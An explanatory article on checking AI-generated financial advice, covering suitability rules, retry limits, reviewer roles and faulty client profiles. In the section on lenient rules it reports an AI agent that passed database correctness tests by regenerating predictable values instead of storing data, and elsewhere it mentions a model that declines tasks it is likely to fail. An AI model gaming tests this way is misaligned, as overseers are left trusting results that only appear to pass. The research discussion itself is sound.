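# When a failed AI recommendation should go to a human reviewer, and how the client profile informs the review

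## How automated recommendations are checked before a client sees them

An automated recommendation is a software system's proposal that a particular person do something, such as put savings into a fund, start a medicine or accept a loan. Many organisations send a recommendation to the person only after it passes a check. A suitability check tests whether the recommendation fits the person's knowledge, finances, aims and needs. A safety check tests whether it could cause serious harm. Someone must decide in advance what happens to recommendations that fail.

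Investment advice has the most detailed suitability rules. In the European Union they come from MiFID II, the directive on investment services, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explains to firms how to apply them. ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) define robo-advice as investment advice or portfolio management that a firm provides, wholly or partly, through an automated or semi-automated client-facing system. The definition covers both a short questionnaire that leads to one of five model portfolios and a language model that discusses a client's savings in ordinary prose.

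The proportion of people who use AI for advice about money depends a good deal on the question asked. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), drew on an April 2026 survey of 5,026 UK consumers. Of those who did any personal finance task, 16% used AI for at least one; of those who reviewed their investments, 20% did. Use was higher among people choosing a product. Corporate Adviser, a trade magazine, reports figures from the same survey of 29% for pensions, 34% for shares and 45% for debt advice, though the pension figure is based on only about 250 people. Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, which sets out the survey results, adds that 61% of those using AI for money tasks had it suggest what they should do. Across six common products, 62% to 80% of AI users compared its advice with other information, 14%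 to 25% followed its suggestion, and 13% to 21% spoke to a person at a financial firm.

The French markets regulator, the AMF, found in autumn 2025 that 11% of adults in France used AI for information before investing, while 42% used their bank or adviser. Commercial surveys vary more widely. AP's *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (2026) reports a Gallup poll for the financial firm Edward Jones, which found that about one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year turned to AI. Lloyds Banking Group put the share of UK adults who did so at 56% in 2025, according to ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation*. The FCA's figures are more reliable for the UK because they separate different kinds of task.

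Much of this use probably bypasses regulated firms. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports 728 responses to a survey of firms in the third quarter of 2025. The main result was that firms keep 87% of their AI use cases internal, according to Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal*. When a general-purpose chatbot suggests a fund, no regulated adviser checks the answer before the reader sees it, and only 40% of the UK respondents knew that they would have no formal route to redress. The discussion below covers organisations that do run a check.

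### From client profile to release or block

The example from here on is an invented client who is 62 and has €80,000 in savings. She needs €30,000 of it in 18 months and has never invested. She rates her risk tolerance, meaning how much risk she is willing to take, at 8 out of 10. These facts and stated preferences make up her client profile, which both the recommendation and its checks rely on.

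The generator, the part of the system that produces proposals, reads the profile and the firm's product data. It proposes that she put €60,000 into a fund that she cannot sell for five years. It might have selected this fund because a rating of 8 suggests higher-risk products, and funds that tie money up often promise a better return in exchange.

Software then tests whether the proposal is usable at all. Does the fund exist, does the firm offer it, does she have €60,000? An output that fails here is an invalid recommendation, because nobody could assess it or carry it out. This one passes, and the suitability check begins. The relevant sum is short:

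€80,000 − €60,000 = €20,000 still available

The client needs €30,000 in 18 months, but the fund would lock up her money for 60 months, leaving her €10,000 short. The check therefore blocks the proposal, making it a blocked recommendation, which is one that is well formed but withheld because it failed. The client sees neither the fund's name nor the amount. The system keeps the proposal, the profile and the reason for the block. If the proposal had passed, the firm would have released it with a written explanation of why it suited her.

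That calculation needs the date of her expense and the length of the lock-up, as well as the amounts. The length of the lock-up comes from the firm's product records, and if the five-year term is missing from them, the check can't compare it with the date of her expense. ESMA therefore asks firms to keep product information accurate and current, and warns them against relying on a single data provider to classify complex products.

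Prescriptions are checked in a similar way. Suppose a doctor, or a system that suggests treatments, proposes amoxicillin for a chest infection. Before the order reaches the pharmacy, prescribing software compares it with the patient's recorded allergies and current medicines. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so a recorded penicillin allergy stops the order or raises a warning. Ordering ibuprofen for a patient who already takes the blood thinner warfarin also raises a warning, because the combination makes serious bleeding more likely. The patient's record serves the same purpose as the client profile and has the same weakness, since the software cannot catch an allergy that nobody recorded. The prescribing software runs a safety check, which looks for harm, whereas a suitability check also depends on what the client wants the money for.

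### What suitability consists of

ESMA uses "suitability assessment" to mean the whole process of collecting information about a client and then judging, with a solid understanding of a given product, whether it suits the client. The assessment applies equally to advice to buy, hold, sell or refrain from buying. It has three parts, and a product must pass all three.

*Knowledge and experience* concerns whether the client can understand the investment. For complex products, ESMA expects a firm to establish whether the client understands the mechanism that makes the product complex, and whether and for how long she has traded similar products. The invented client has no experience, but her knowledge is unknown, since a retired accountant who has never bought a share may still understand a lock-up.

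*Financial situation* covers income and how secure it is, assets and how quickly the client can turn them into cash, and commitments such as debts. A firm uses these to work out the client's capacity for loss, which is how much she can lose and still meet her needs. This client has already earmarked €30,000 of her savings, so she could afford to lose at most €50,000. The true figure may be far lower, because her profile doesn't cover income, pension or debts, and at 62 she may soon start living on her savings. ESMA lists closeness to retirement among the facts that can change both a client's finances and her objectives.

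*Investment objectives* include what the money is for, how long the client is prepared to leave it invested, and her risk tolerance. The deciding factor in the example is the holding period, which ESMA asks firms to consider whenever they recommend an illiquid product (one the client cannot readily sell).

Risk tolerance is a client's attitude to risk, while capacity for loss depends on her circumstances. They are easy to confuse because both sound like measures of how much risk she should take, but a client can be relaxed about losing money she will badly need. Her risk tolerance score of 8 out of 10, even if accurate (ESMA tells firms to avoid self-assessment here), does not increase the €20,000 she would have left.

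### Rules, scores and language models as checkers

The generator and the checker are usually separate programs because they do different jobs. The generator benefits from flexibility as it searches a large range of products for one that appeals to the client and fits, while the checker has to apply the same limits to every client. If one model did both jobs, the misreading that led it to propose the five-year fund could easily lead it to approve the fund too. Separation also lets a firm test the checker by counting how many known bad proposals get through, and replace the generator without rewriting the limits. The two are only partly independent, though, because both read the same profile. If the client had typed 18 years instead of 18 months, both would have used the wrong figure.

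The simplest checker is a fixed rule. For the example, let *S* be the client's savings, *A* the amount the proposal ties up, *N* the amount she needs, *T* the months until she needs it and *L* the months of the lock-up. The rule blocks the proposal if

*S* − *A* < *N* and *L* > *T*

Both conditions hold, because 20,000 is less than 30,000 and 60 is greater than 18. The rule always gives the same result for the same inputs, and anyone can see the reason for it. It is also easy to document, and ESMA asks firms to document the design of their algorithms, including decision rules where relevant, to keep test cases and results, and to record every change.

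The rule covers only what the people who wrote it thought of. If the proposal were for €50,000 in the same fund, exactly €30,000 would remain, so the rule would let it through. A first-time investor would then have all the money she doesn't need for her planned expense tied up for five years, with nothing set aside for a broken boiler. Catching that takes more rules, on reserves, experience and concentration. For concentration, ESMA suggests that firms might set thresholds in advance for how much of a portfolio depends on a single issuer.

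A statistical score combines many features of the client and the product into one number and compares it with a threshold. It can be a weighted average, or the output of a model trained on past recommendations that experts judged suitable or unsuitable. A trained score can pick up combinations that no written rule covers, and it can rank doubtful cases by how doubtful they are. However, good values offset bad ones. Suppose a firm rates the five-year fund from 1 to 10 on three risks and gives it 2 for credit risk (a borrower fails to pay), 3 for market risk (prices fall) and 9 for liquidity risk (the holder cannot sell). The average is about 4.7, so the fund passes against a tolerance of 8, even though its liquidity risk is above that tolerance.

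ESMA says firms should not balance liquidity risk against other risk indicators, because it should be compared with how long the client is willing to hold the investment. A score can therefore be used alongside the liquidity rule but should not replace it. Trained scores are also subject to what Mills calls model drift. Products and consumer behaviour change, so a model that performed well at launch may perform worse later even if nobody has altered it.

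A language model can also act as a judge. It receives the profile, the proposal and a written list of criteria, and returns a verdict with reasons. Its advantage is that it can read free text. If the client had written in a comment box that her expense might fall due sooner than planned, a rule that reads only the date field would miss the comment, but a language model might catch it.

Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIJIANBENCH*, used such a judge in a benchmark of AI investment advisers. They ran the advisers with simulated investors on Chinese fund-market data from 2021 to 2026, and a language model then rated the advisers' messages for compliance, accuracy and personalisation. Compliance worked as a gate. With *C* = 1 for an adviser that complied throughout and *C* = 0 for any other, the total score was

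*S*<sub>Total</sub> = 0 if *C* = 0

*S*<sub>Total</sub> = *w*<sub>I</sub>*S*<sub>I</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>*S*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>C</sub>*S*<sub>Content</sub> if *C* = 1

where the three terms are weighted scores for the investor's results, for business value and for the content of the advice. However well the simulated investors did, the gains could not buy back a breach. ESMA's treatment of liquidity risk follows the same logic, and it seems the right one for any check with the power to block.

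The benchmark is weaker evidence on whether a language model should screen live advice. The judge rated simulated conversations after they had ended, so it never had to stop a message before a client saw it. Gong and colleagues compared its ratings with those of human experts, and a firm would need to do the same with its own products and clients. They also found that accurate, personalised and compliant messages did not bring proportionally better results for the investor over time, so there is a limit to how much checking messages alone can improve those results. Mills points out that models may answer similar questions differently when the wording, context or settings vary. A firm may have to show why it treated one client differently from another, and variation in the judge's ratings would be a weak explanation.

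For these reasons, it makes sense to enforce hard limits with fixed rules and to use scores and language models to find problems the rules miss. A score or a language model can then block a recommendation that passes the rules, but it can't lift a block that a rule has imposed. The rule alone is enough for the invented client's case.

### Three human roles

People often say a system like this has a "human in the loop". The phrase can mean that a person approves every recommendation, decides the cases the system cannot settle, or supervises the system as a whole. Mills draws a similar distinction between approval before action, review by exception and supervision while a workflow runs, and notes that the choice among them affects both accountability and redress.

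To illustrate how much the jobs differ, suppose a firm's system produces 10,000 recommendations a month and the check blocks 300 of them.

An approver reads all 10,000 recommendations. At five minutes each, that takes about 830 hours a month, the work of between five and six full-time staff. But when the check wrongly passes a bad recommendation, only the approver, of the three, can stop it before it reaches the client.

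The automated system escalates some cases to a reviewer, a human with the authority to settle them. Even if the firm escalated all 300 blocked recommendations, one full-time reviewer could spend half an hour on each. That is six times as long as the approver has per case, at a fraction of the cost. But the reviewer never sees the other 9,700 recommendations, so would miss the €50,000 version of the client's proposal if the check let it through.

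A supervisor oversees the system and may open individual client files only as part of a sample. They review block rates, complaints, test results and changes to the rules. A supervisor might notice that the generator keeps proposing five-year funds to people with expenses due within two years, and have it corrected. ESMA asks firms to have enough staff and technology to monitor their algorithms through timely review of the advice given, and to have procedures for handling errors, which can include suspending advice altogether.

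A firm with only a supervisor can truthfully claim that humans oversee its advice, even though no human looks at the client's €60,000 proposal. Under ESMA's guidance, which removes some of this ambiguity, a firm that offers robo-advice should explain to clients exactly how far humans are involved, and whether and how they can ask to deal with a person.

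## Kinds of failed check and what to try before calling a human

When the suitability check blocks the €60,000 proposal, the system can respond in several ways. It can *retry* by generating a new proposal, or *repair* the existing one by changing a specific part and checking it again. It can ask the client a question or fall back on a *safe default*, an outcome the firm approved in advance, such as leaving the money in her deposit account. It can also refuse to recommend anything, or escalate the case to a human reviewer. The best first response depends on why the check failed.

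| Cause | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | The amounts exceed the client's savings | Repair, using the error message |
| Ineligible product | The fund accepts only professional investors | Repair by substitution, or refusal if the law bars the whole category |
| Conflict with the profile | The lock-up outlasts the date of an expense | A limited number of retries, with the broken limit stated |
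| Danger to the client | Ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin | Escalation |
| Missing or contradictory data | No figure for income | A question to whoever holds the fact |
| Uncertain checker | Two language-model judges disagree | Safe default while the check runs again, then escalation |
| Faulty rule | The rule compares months with years | Escalation, and correction of the rule |

The hard cases are those in which the system records one cause and the real one is another.

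### Problems with the proposal

Repair suits malformed output when only one correction is possible, such as moving an amount into the right field. The generator needs the error message. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), which has a language model write safety-critical software, reports a case in which ten fresh attempts without feedback all contained the same clash with a reserved word, and two of the three verification tools rejected all ten.

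A repair that changes amounts is riskier. Suppose the generator puts €60,000 into a fund and €30,000 into a savings account for the client, who has only €80,000. Software could scale both amounts down to fit, to €53,333 and €26,667, but that would leave her €3,333 short of the €30,000 she needs. The generator may also have counted money she expects to receive, rather than made an arithmetic mistake. If she mentioned in a comment box that she expects to inherit €10,000, the system should ask her about the inheritance before it changes anything.

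An ineligible product exists, but the organisation can't provide it to this person. The system can usually drop it from the list and let the generator choose again, but the replacement may be unsafe. Suppose a doctor orders a particular antibiotic because the patient is allergic to penicillin. The hospital doesn't stock it, so the software treats the order as a stock problem and substitutes amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin. A colleague recorded the allergy in the notes but not in the allergy field. The safety check reads only that field, so it will miss the problem.

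When a recommendation conflicts with the profile, the system should tell the generator which limit it broke. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why agents built on small language models repeat a call that has just failed. It concludes that the context must change after a failure, but not by adding the failed action itself. For the invented client, this suggests adding "tie up no more than €50,000 beyond month 18" to the request and leaving out the rejected proposal.

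Some conflicts have no solution. If the client wants a return of 8% a year with no possibility of loss, every proposal will fail because the problem is in the request. The system should tell her that it can't find such a product and ask which aim matters more to her.

### Problems that involve the client's situation

When a client is in danger, the system should escalate to a human without retrying, because a single wrong pass could do serious harm. The danger can look like an ordinary conflict with the client's objectives. Suppose a caller who claims to work for a 74-year-old client's bank is dictating her answers. She has always described her savings as long-term, but she asks the system to sell everything today. The check blocks the sale because it conflicts with her objectives, so the system tries smaller sales until one passes, and that sale still sends the caller money.

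When a check fails because data is missing or contradictory, the next step is to ask for the correct data, because new proposals won't supply it. The right person to ask isn't always the client. If the fund's record is missing the lock-up period, for example, the firm's product team can supply it, but the client can't.

A blank field must also never count as a pass. A rule that blocks a fund when its lock-up is longer than 18 months may pass every fund whose lock-up field is empty, and the log will show a successful check. Software verification has a similar problem. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) reproduced a system in which a language model writes code for an automatic verifier to test. The verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts, but only 1.9% carried a proof tied to the specification's requirements.

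### Problems with the check

A check can be inconclusive because it didn't run properly or because it ran and gave no clear answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes whether a verifier ran reliably on the right item from whether its judgment is any good. If the check timed out, the system should run it again on the same proposal. If the system asks for a new proposal instead, it can end up selecting a fund because its paperwork is short. For example, if the judge times out on long fund documents and the system logs each timeout as a failure, the generator will keep proposing funds until one has a document short enough for the judge to finish.

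If the check ran but the judges disagree, a human should decide. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) proposes that compliance-checking systems ask for human arbitration when the spread of scores across a panel of language models exceeds a set threshold. Dussert tested four small models on 49 annotated cases covering rules such as data protection and transparency. Their agreement with the annotations ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%, and changing the order of the questions lowered it by up to 25 percentage points. Agreement among judges this weak is therefore a poor reason to release a recommendation. Dussert left it to later work to determine whether disagreement identifies the cases that need a human.

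A faulty rule is the hardest cause to recognise because the check still runs and returns a definite answer. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checking programs written by language models. Those written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra explicitly rejected 545 of 1,566 correct cases (35%), although 99.6% of their outputs were valid.

Suppose an update to the liquidity rule records the time until a client's expense in years but leaves the lock-up in months. If the expense is 18 months away, the rule compares the 3 months' notice on an account with 1.5 and blocks a suitable proposal because the lock-up appears too long. Retries will eventually produce an instant-access account that passes but pays less interest, and nothing in this client's record will look wrong. A supervisor could spot the fault from a sudden rise in blocks under that rule across many clients.

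A rule can also be too lenient. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent told to speed up a database. It made the database six times faster and passed every correctness test by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing them. Nobody had written down that a database must store what users give it. The paper argues that repeated attempts and tests can't close such gaps because the requirements stay the same throughout, so humans have to revise them. The liquidity rule has such a gap at exactly €50,000, and a generator given the limit may well propose that amount.

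### Retrying against an imperfect checker

Retrying can do harm because the checker sometimes passes an unsuitable proposal. Suppose it passes 95% of suitable proposals and 10% of unsuitable ones. Call a client *difficult* if 95% of the generator's proposals for her are unsuitable, perhaps because few of the firm's products suit someone in her position. Assume for now that proposals are independent of one another, and that the checker's errors are too.

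Out of 1,000 proposals for difficult clients, 950 are unsuitable and 50 are suitable. The checker passes 95 of the unsuitable ones and about 47 of the suitable ones. So two thirds of the proposals that pass are unsuitable, even though the checker catches 90% of the unsuitable ones.

With one attempt, 9.5% of difficult clients receive unsuitable advice and about 86% receive nothing. Each retry gives those left over another chance to receive a proposal that passes, and two times in three it will be the wrong one. Each attempt fails with probability 0.8575, so the share of difficult clients who receive unsuitable advice within *n* attempts is

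⅔ × (1 − 0.8575<sup>*n*</sup>)

| Attempts allowed | Unsuitable advice | Suitable advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.8% | 85.8% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 8.8% | 73.5% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 12.3% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 17.9% | 46.4% |
| No limit | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |

Allowing five attempts instead of one raises the share of difficult clients who receive unsuitable advice from 9.5% to about 36%. The system's log would appear to show an improvement, because the share with an approved recommendation rises from 14% to 54%.

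Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the general formula. If *a* is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all, the chance of ending up with a correct answer after *N* attempts is

(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>)

The ratio *a*/*s* is a ceiling that no number of attempts can raise. In the example it is one third.

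Without the assumption of independence, the result depends on whether the checker's blind spots involve particular clients or particular products. If one difficult client in ten has mistyped the date of her expense, the checker might pass every unsuitable proposal for her and none for the other nine. The first attempt would still give 9.5% of difficult clients unsuitable advice, but four more attempts would add almost nothing to that figure. If the blind spots involve particular products, such as funds with no recorded lock-up, each retry draws another product that the checker might wrongly pass, and the 36% stands.

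Assuming that errors are independent also makes repeated checking look more effective than it is. If they were independent, requiring proposals to pass a second check would cut the share of unsuitable ones that get through from 10% to 1%. With either kind of blind spot, the second check would pass whatever the first one passed. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore gives each case its own false acceptance rate.

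Data on language-model judges support this. Iyengar's analysis includes 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems, each rated by eight judges, and a third of these answers were accepted by at least six judges. Using the majority verdict from nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of a single call, slightly raised the acceptance of wrong answers, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of science questions, however, nine calls increased the share of correct final answers by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. A firm would therefore have to test whether extra checks help with its own products.

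When the generator and the checker share a false premise, adding more proposals or tests may not help. *Verification Trap* (2026), which studies this problem in code generation, separates remedies that still rely on the original checker from those that bring in evidence less tied to it. For a mistyped date, that evidence could be the invoice for the expense.

### Research on resampling

The earliest of these studies is *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). At the time, many researchers hoped that a weak language model could match a strong one by retrying until its answer passed a test. The study used programming problems that come with a basic set of tests and a much more thorough set. The basic tests were the imperfect checker, and the thorough tests showed which of the accepted programs worked.

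Programs that passed the basic tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of their passing programs were faulty.

They then gave 1 point for a correct program, nothing for giving up, and a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for a faulty program that passed the basic tests. They drew 200 programs per problem from each model, shuffled the order 1,000 times and calculated the average score for each limit on attempts. When the penalty was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero attempts. However, the basic tests never rejected a correct program, whereas a real suitability check will sometimes reject a suitable recommendation.

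Iyengar (2026) extends these results beyond programming to maths, science and software repair, using 26 models and several types of checker. Generating a correct answer is much easier than picking it out. On one set of maths problems, Llama-3-8B produced at least one correct answer to 98% of them given enough attempts, but choosing the most common answer got only about 43% right.

Iyengar also found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a strong model makes fewer mistakes but a larger share of them pass the tests. A firm that upgrades its generator should measure again how many unsuitable proposals its checker passes, because the rate may have risen above 10%.

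### Repeated failure as evidence about the client

Difficult clients aren't identified in advance, but each failure is evidence that a client is one of them. Suppose 10% of clients are difficult and the other 90% are ordinary clients, for whom 10% of proposals are unsuitable. An attempt for an ordinary client fails 13.5% of the time. In 9% of attempts the checker rejects an unsuitable proposal, and in 4.5% it blocks a suitable one by mistake.

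Of 1,000 clients, 100 are difficult and 900 are ordinary. The first attempt fails for about 86 of the difficult clients and 122 of the ordinary ones, so a client whose first attempt fails has a 41% chance of being difficult. The second attempt also fails for about 74 of the difficult clients and 16 of the ordinary ones, which raises the chance to 82%. The third also fails for about 63 difficult clients and 2 ordinary ones, which raises it to 97%.

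It follows that a pass means less the later it comes:

| Failures so far | Chance that the client is difficult | Chance that the next proposal to pass is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2% |
| 1 | 41% | 8% |
| 2 | 82% | 29% |
| 3 | 97% | 55% |

After three failures, a recommendation that passes on the fourth attempt is more likely to be unsuitable than suitable.

*RetryRoute* (Cui, Tang et al., 2026) found the same pattern in image editing. The researchers ran open image-editing models on three benchmarks and had two other models judge the results. After a failure, a retry with the same model succeeded only 17% to 53% as often as a first attempt. For example, FLUX.2 [klein], a fast and cheap model, passed on 67% of edits at the first try, but on only 15% when it retried edits it had just failed. Passes that followed a failure were also less reliable. A separate judge confirmed only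 51% to 75% of them, compared with 84% to 93% of first-try passes. Cui and colleagues conclude that systems should be stricter about accepting a pass that follows a failure.

Switching to a different generator works better than retrying the same one. Another model succeeded on about 45% of the edits that FLUX.2 [klein] had just failed, compared with 15% when FLUX.2 [klein] tried again. But on one of the benchmarks, the second model's success rate fell from 73% on all edits to 44% on those FLUX.2 [klein] had failed, because some edits are hard for every model. An investment firm that switches generators should therefore still count the first one's failures when deciding whether to call a human.

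### A limit on retries

These figures are enough to derive a limit on further attempts. Following Stroebl and colleagues, let a suitable recommendation be worth 1, no recommendation 0, and an unsuitable one −*c*. Another attempt is worthwhile only if the chance that it releases a suitable recommendation is more than *c* times the chance that it releases an unsuitable one.

- The first retry releases something suitable 52.1% of the time and something unsuitable 4.5% of the time, a ratio of 11.5.
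- For the second retry the chances are 19.5% and 7.9%, a ratio of about 2.5.
- For the third they are 7.5% and 9.2%, a ratio of 0.8.

The system should not retry a third time, even if unsuitable advice does only as much harm as suitable advice does good. It can retry twice if the harm is twice the good, but only once if the harm is four times the good, and not at all if it is more than 11.5 times. For a product that could cost someone her pension, one retry seems to be the most a firm could defend on these numbers, and not retrying would often be better.

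The limit on retries should be even lower when a competent reviewer is available, because the calculation gives no value to stopping, yet a reviewer may find a suitable product that the generator missed. A firm with fewer difficult clients or a more accurate checker could allow more retries. It can estimate its own rates by having experts judge a sample of proposals, including some that passed only after a failure.

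Experiments in other fields also suggest keeping the retry limit low. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) had three language models repair faulty configuration files for computer infrastructure, with a checker reporting what was still wrong. Of the failures the models could fix, they fixed nearly all within two retries, and a third retry added only 2 percentage points on average.

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) asks how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. The best division gives few or no extra attempts to problems that look hopeless, yet at least 13 of the 221 papers Bae surveyed give the hardest problems the most. With an almost perfect checker and good information about which problems were solvable, concentrating on the promising ones raised the share solved from 14% to 27% on the hardest set. The benefit shrank by about 40% when the checker accepted 2% of wrong answers, and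 almost disappeared at 5%. Rejecting 20% of correct answers did little damage. Bae concludes that the false acceptance rate must be low relative to the model's success rate. The difficult client's case does not meet this condition, because the checker passes 10% of unsuitable proposals and only 5% of proposals are suitable.

The system has to keep one count of failed checks for each client and purpose. Earlier failures are still relevant to her case if the client closes the page and starts again, or if the system repairs a proposal instead of replacing it. A timeout does not add to the count, because the check produced no result.

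### Safe defaults and refusal

When the retries run out, the system needs a fallback, either until a human takes over or in place of one. The worst choice is to release the best of the rejected attempts. *CollabVR* (2026), which generates video step by step, does this by design. Its checker accepted 49.5% of clips at the first attempt and another 14.7% after one or two retries. For the remaining 35.9%, every attempt failed, and the system passed the best one to the next step. That may be tolerable for a video, but an AI adviser that did the same would release advice its own check had rejected.

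A safe default should be an outcome the firm would accept for any client in that situation. Leaving the invented client's €80,000 in her deposit account for a week while a reviewer looks at the case would probably cost her very little, but inflation could cost her a lot over ten years, so the default needs an end date. It also needs its own check, since advice to hold must be suitable too. In medicine, doing nothing can be more dangerous than acting. A patient with a serious chest infection can't wait a week for an antibiotic, so the default there would have to be an urgent call to a doctor.

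Refusal is right when no acceptable recommendation exists and a reviewer could not change that, as with the client who wants an 8% return and no risk. But a system that can refuse may do so whenever a case is slightly awkward. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) tested for this with a language model that often declined to answer, by forcing it to attempt every task. The model failed 86% of the tasks it would have declined, compared with 58% of all tasks, so it tended to decline tasks it was more likely to fail. It would still have got 14% of the declined tasks right. An advice firm could run a similar test by having reviewers work through a sample of refused cases and count how many had a suitable recommendation.

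A system should stop trying sooner when its fallback is more useful to the client. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trained a single model with five different values for falling back, from 0 to 0.8. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one nothing, a fallback worth 0.8 means the model should answer only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right. A refusal that just ends the conversation is worth little to the client, who may take the same question to a general-purpose chatbot. A refusal that gives the reason and offers an appointment with an adviser is worth much more.

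## When the client profile itself is the reason for review

The invented client's profile looks odd because she has never invested yet rates her risk tolerance at 8 out of 10. If the 8 is a mistake, retrying the recommendation won't correct it.

A profile can be faulty in four ways. Information may be *missing*, like her income, pension and debts. It may be *out of date*, because she has retired since she gave it. It may be *contradictory*, when two answers are hard to reconcile. Or it may be *unreliable*, when an answer is recent and fits the others but she would answer differently if asked again.

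These faults matter even when a recommendation passes. Suppose the generator proposes putting €45,000 into a share fund that she can sell on any day. She keeps €35,000, enough for her €30,000 expense, and the fund fits a tolerance of 8, so the proposal passes. If share prices then fall by 40%, she loses €18,000. A client with a good pension could absorb that loss, but one who is about to live on her savings probably couldn't. This profile doesn't show which she is. A firm should therefore test the profile before it generates any proposals, and a serious fault should trigger an escalation whether or not a recommendation has failed.

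### Missing and out-of-date information

According to ESMA, a firm cannot give advice without the necessary information. Questionnaires should generally not let clients skip questions, especially about their finances. In its 2017 response to draft guidelines, the Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group, which advises ESMA, proposed an exception that would let firms accept "not applicable" in limited circumstances, but the firm would decide whether it needed the answer and would record why if it didn't.

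A gap in the client profile is easy to overlook when a language model writes the proposal, because the model will produce a proposal anyway. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) reports that, by default, Llama leaned towards low risk, Gemini was moderately risky and very consistent, and GPT was moderately aggressive and varied the most. If the risk question is blank, the client's exposure to shares may depend on which company supplied the model.

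ESMA has let firms fill one kind of gap with a default. When clients' sustainability preferences became part of the assessment, firms could treat existing clients as neutral until their next profile update. That preference has little bearing on how much a client can afford to lose. A wrong guess about it might disappoint her, but a wrong guess about her income could leave her unable to pay her bills.

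EU law may soon require firms to collect less client information for some products. The European Commission's *Request to ESMA for technical advice on the implementation of the amendments* (2026) describes a new category, "simple advice", that would not require firms to collect information on knowledge and experience. It would cover only well-diversified, non-complex and cost-efficient products, so a fund with a five-year lock-up seems unlikely to qualify. Firms would also have to explain to clients the consequences of missing or inaccurate information. The Commission expects the rules to apply from about July 2029, though the Parliament and the Council have yet to hold their final votes.

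Information also goes out of date, sometimes because of how a firm stores it. If a firm records a client's plans as "18 months" away, the figure is wrong a month later, whereas a calendar date stays right until her plans change. ESMA asks firms with a continuing client relationship to decide in advance which information they will update, how often, and what they will do if the client doesn't reply. A profile that allows riskier products is likely to need more frequent updates, and an event such as retirement can prompt an update.

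Firms complain that they have to update profiles too often. In ESMA's *Report on Call for Evidence on the retail investor journey* (2026), they propose a full update only when they notice a significant change or the client asks for one, with a simple periodic confirmation that nothing has changed. This would spare clients a lot of repetition, but firms can't notice every significant change. A bank may see that a client's salary has stopped, but an online adviser that holds only her investments won't, and neither would learn of a divorce from her transactions. The confirmation should therefore name the facts her current advice depends on ("You told us you need €30,000 in March 2028"), because people tend to click through a general question. ESMA plans to consider the responses when it decides whether to revise its guidelines.

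### Contradictions and overestimated knowledge

ESMA tells firms to read a client's answers as a whole and to contact the client about any material contradiction. One of its examples, a client with little knowledge or experience and an aggressive attitude to risk, is close to the invented client's case. For robo-advice, ESMA suggests that the questionnaire alert clients when their answers seem inconsistent, or that the system flag those answers for the firm to review or follow up.

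A first-time investor may really be relaxed about losses, so the combination isn't proof of a mistake. The system has to check, but asking "Are you sure about the 8?" won't help much, because she can say yes without learning anything about the scale. ESMA recommends asking what loss a client would accept over a given period. The system could ask this client, "If you invested €50,000 and it was worth €35,000 a year later, what would you do?"

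If she replies that she read the scale backwards and meant to say she was cautious, the system can correct the rating and start again. If she says she would leave the money alone and explains why, the 8 stands, though the €60,000 proposal stays blocked. If she says she wants the highest possible growth but would sell at the first loss, the contradiction remains, and a reviewer should talk to her.

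Clients who overestimate their knowledge will confirm the overestimate if asked, so knowledge needs to be checked differently. ESMA advises firms to test understanding with questions that have a right answer, and warns that overestimation may be more common when clients deal with an automated system. For the five-year fund, the firm could ask what an investor can do if she needs her money back after two years. A client who picks "sell at the market price" has not understood the lock-up.

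Such a test loses its value if the client can repeat it until she passes. A client who guesses among four options passes a one-question test 25% of the time. Given four attempts, each with a new question, she passes at least once 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴). Firms have an incentive to allow repeated attempts. ESMA observes that, in services without advice, some firms' educational tools seem to be knowledge checks designed mainly to give clients access to more products.

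### When a recommendation follows only one answer

A contradiction involving the risk rating matters more if the rating drives the recommendation. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) measured how strongly it does. They created 1,000 synthetic clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, risk tolerance, experience, investment timeline and other characteristics. They sampled clients across the full range of each characteristic and kept the main financial ones almost uncorrelated, so that they could separate the effect of age, for instance, from that of income. Four OpenAI models then divided each client's money among 20 products.

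To see which facts influenced the results, Ross and Lo trained surrogate models, which are simpler statistical models that predict a language model's allocations from the client profiles. A surrogate shows how much each characteristic contributes to its predictions. If *s*<sub>*j*</sub> is the share contributed by characteristic *j*, the feature concentration is

FC = Σ *s*<sub>*j*</sub>²

The sum of the squared weights would be 0.1 if ten client characteristics had equal weight, and 1 if only one mattered. For GPT-4o's allocations to shares, it was 0.78. Risk tolerance had 88.2% of the weight, which contributed 0.778 (0.882²), so the other characteristics added almost nothing to the sum.

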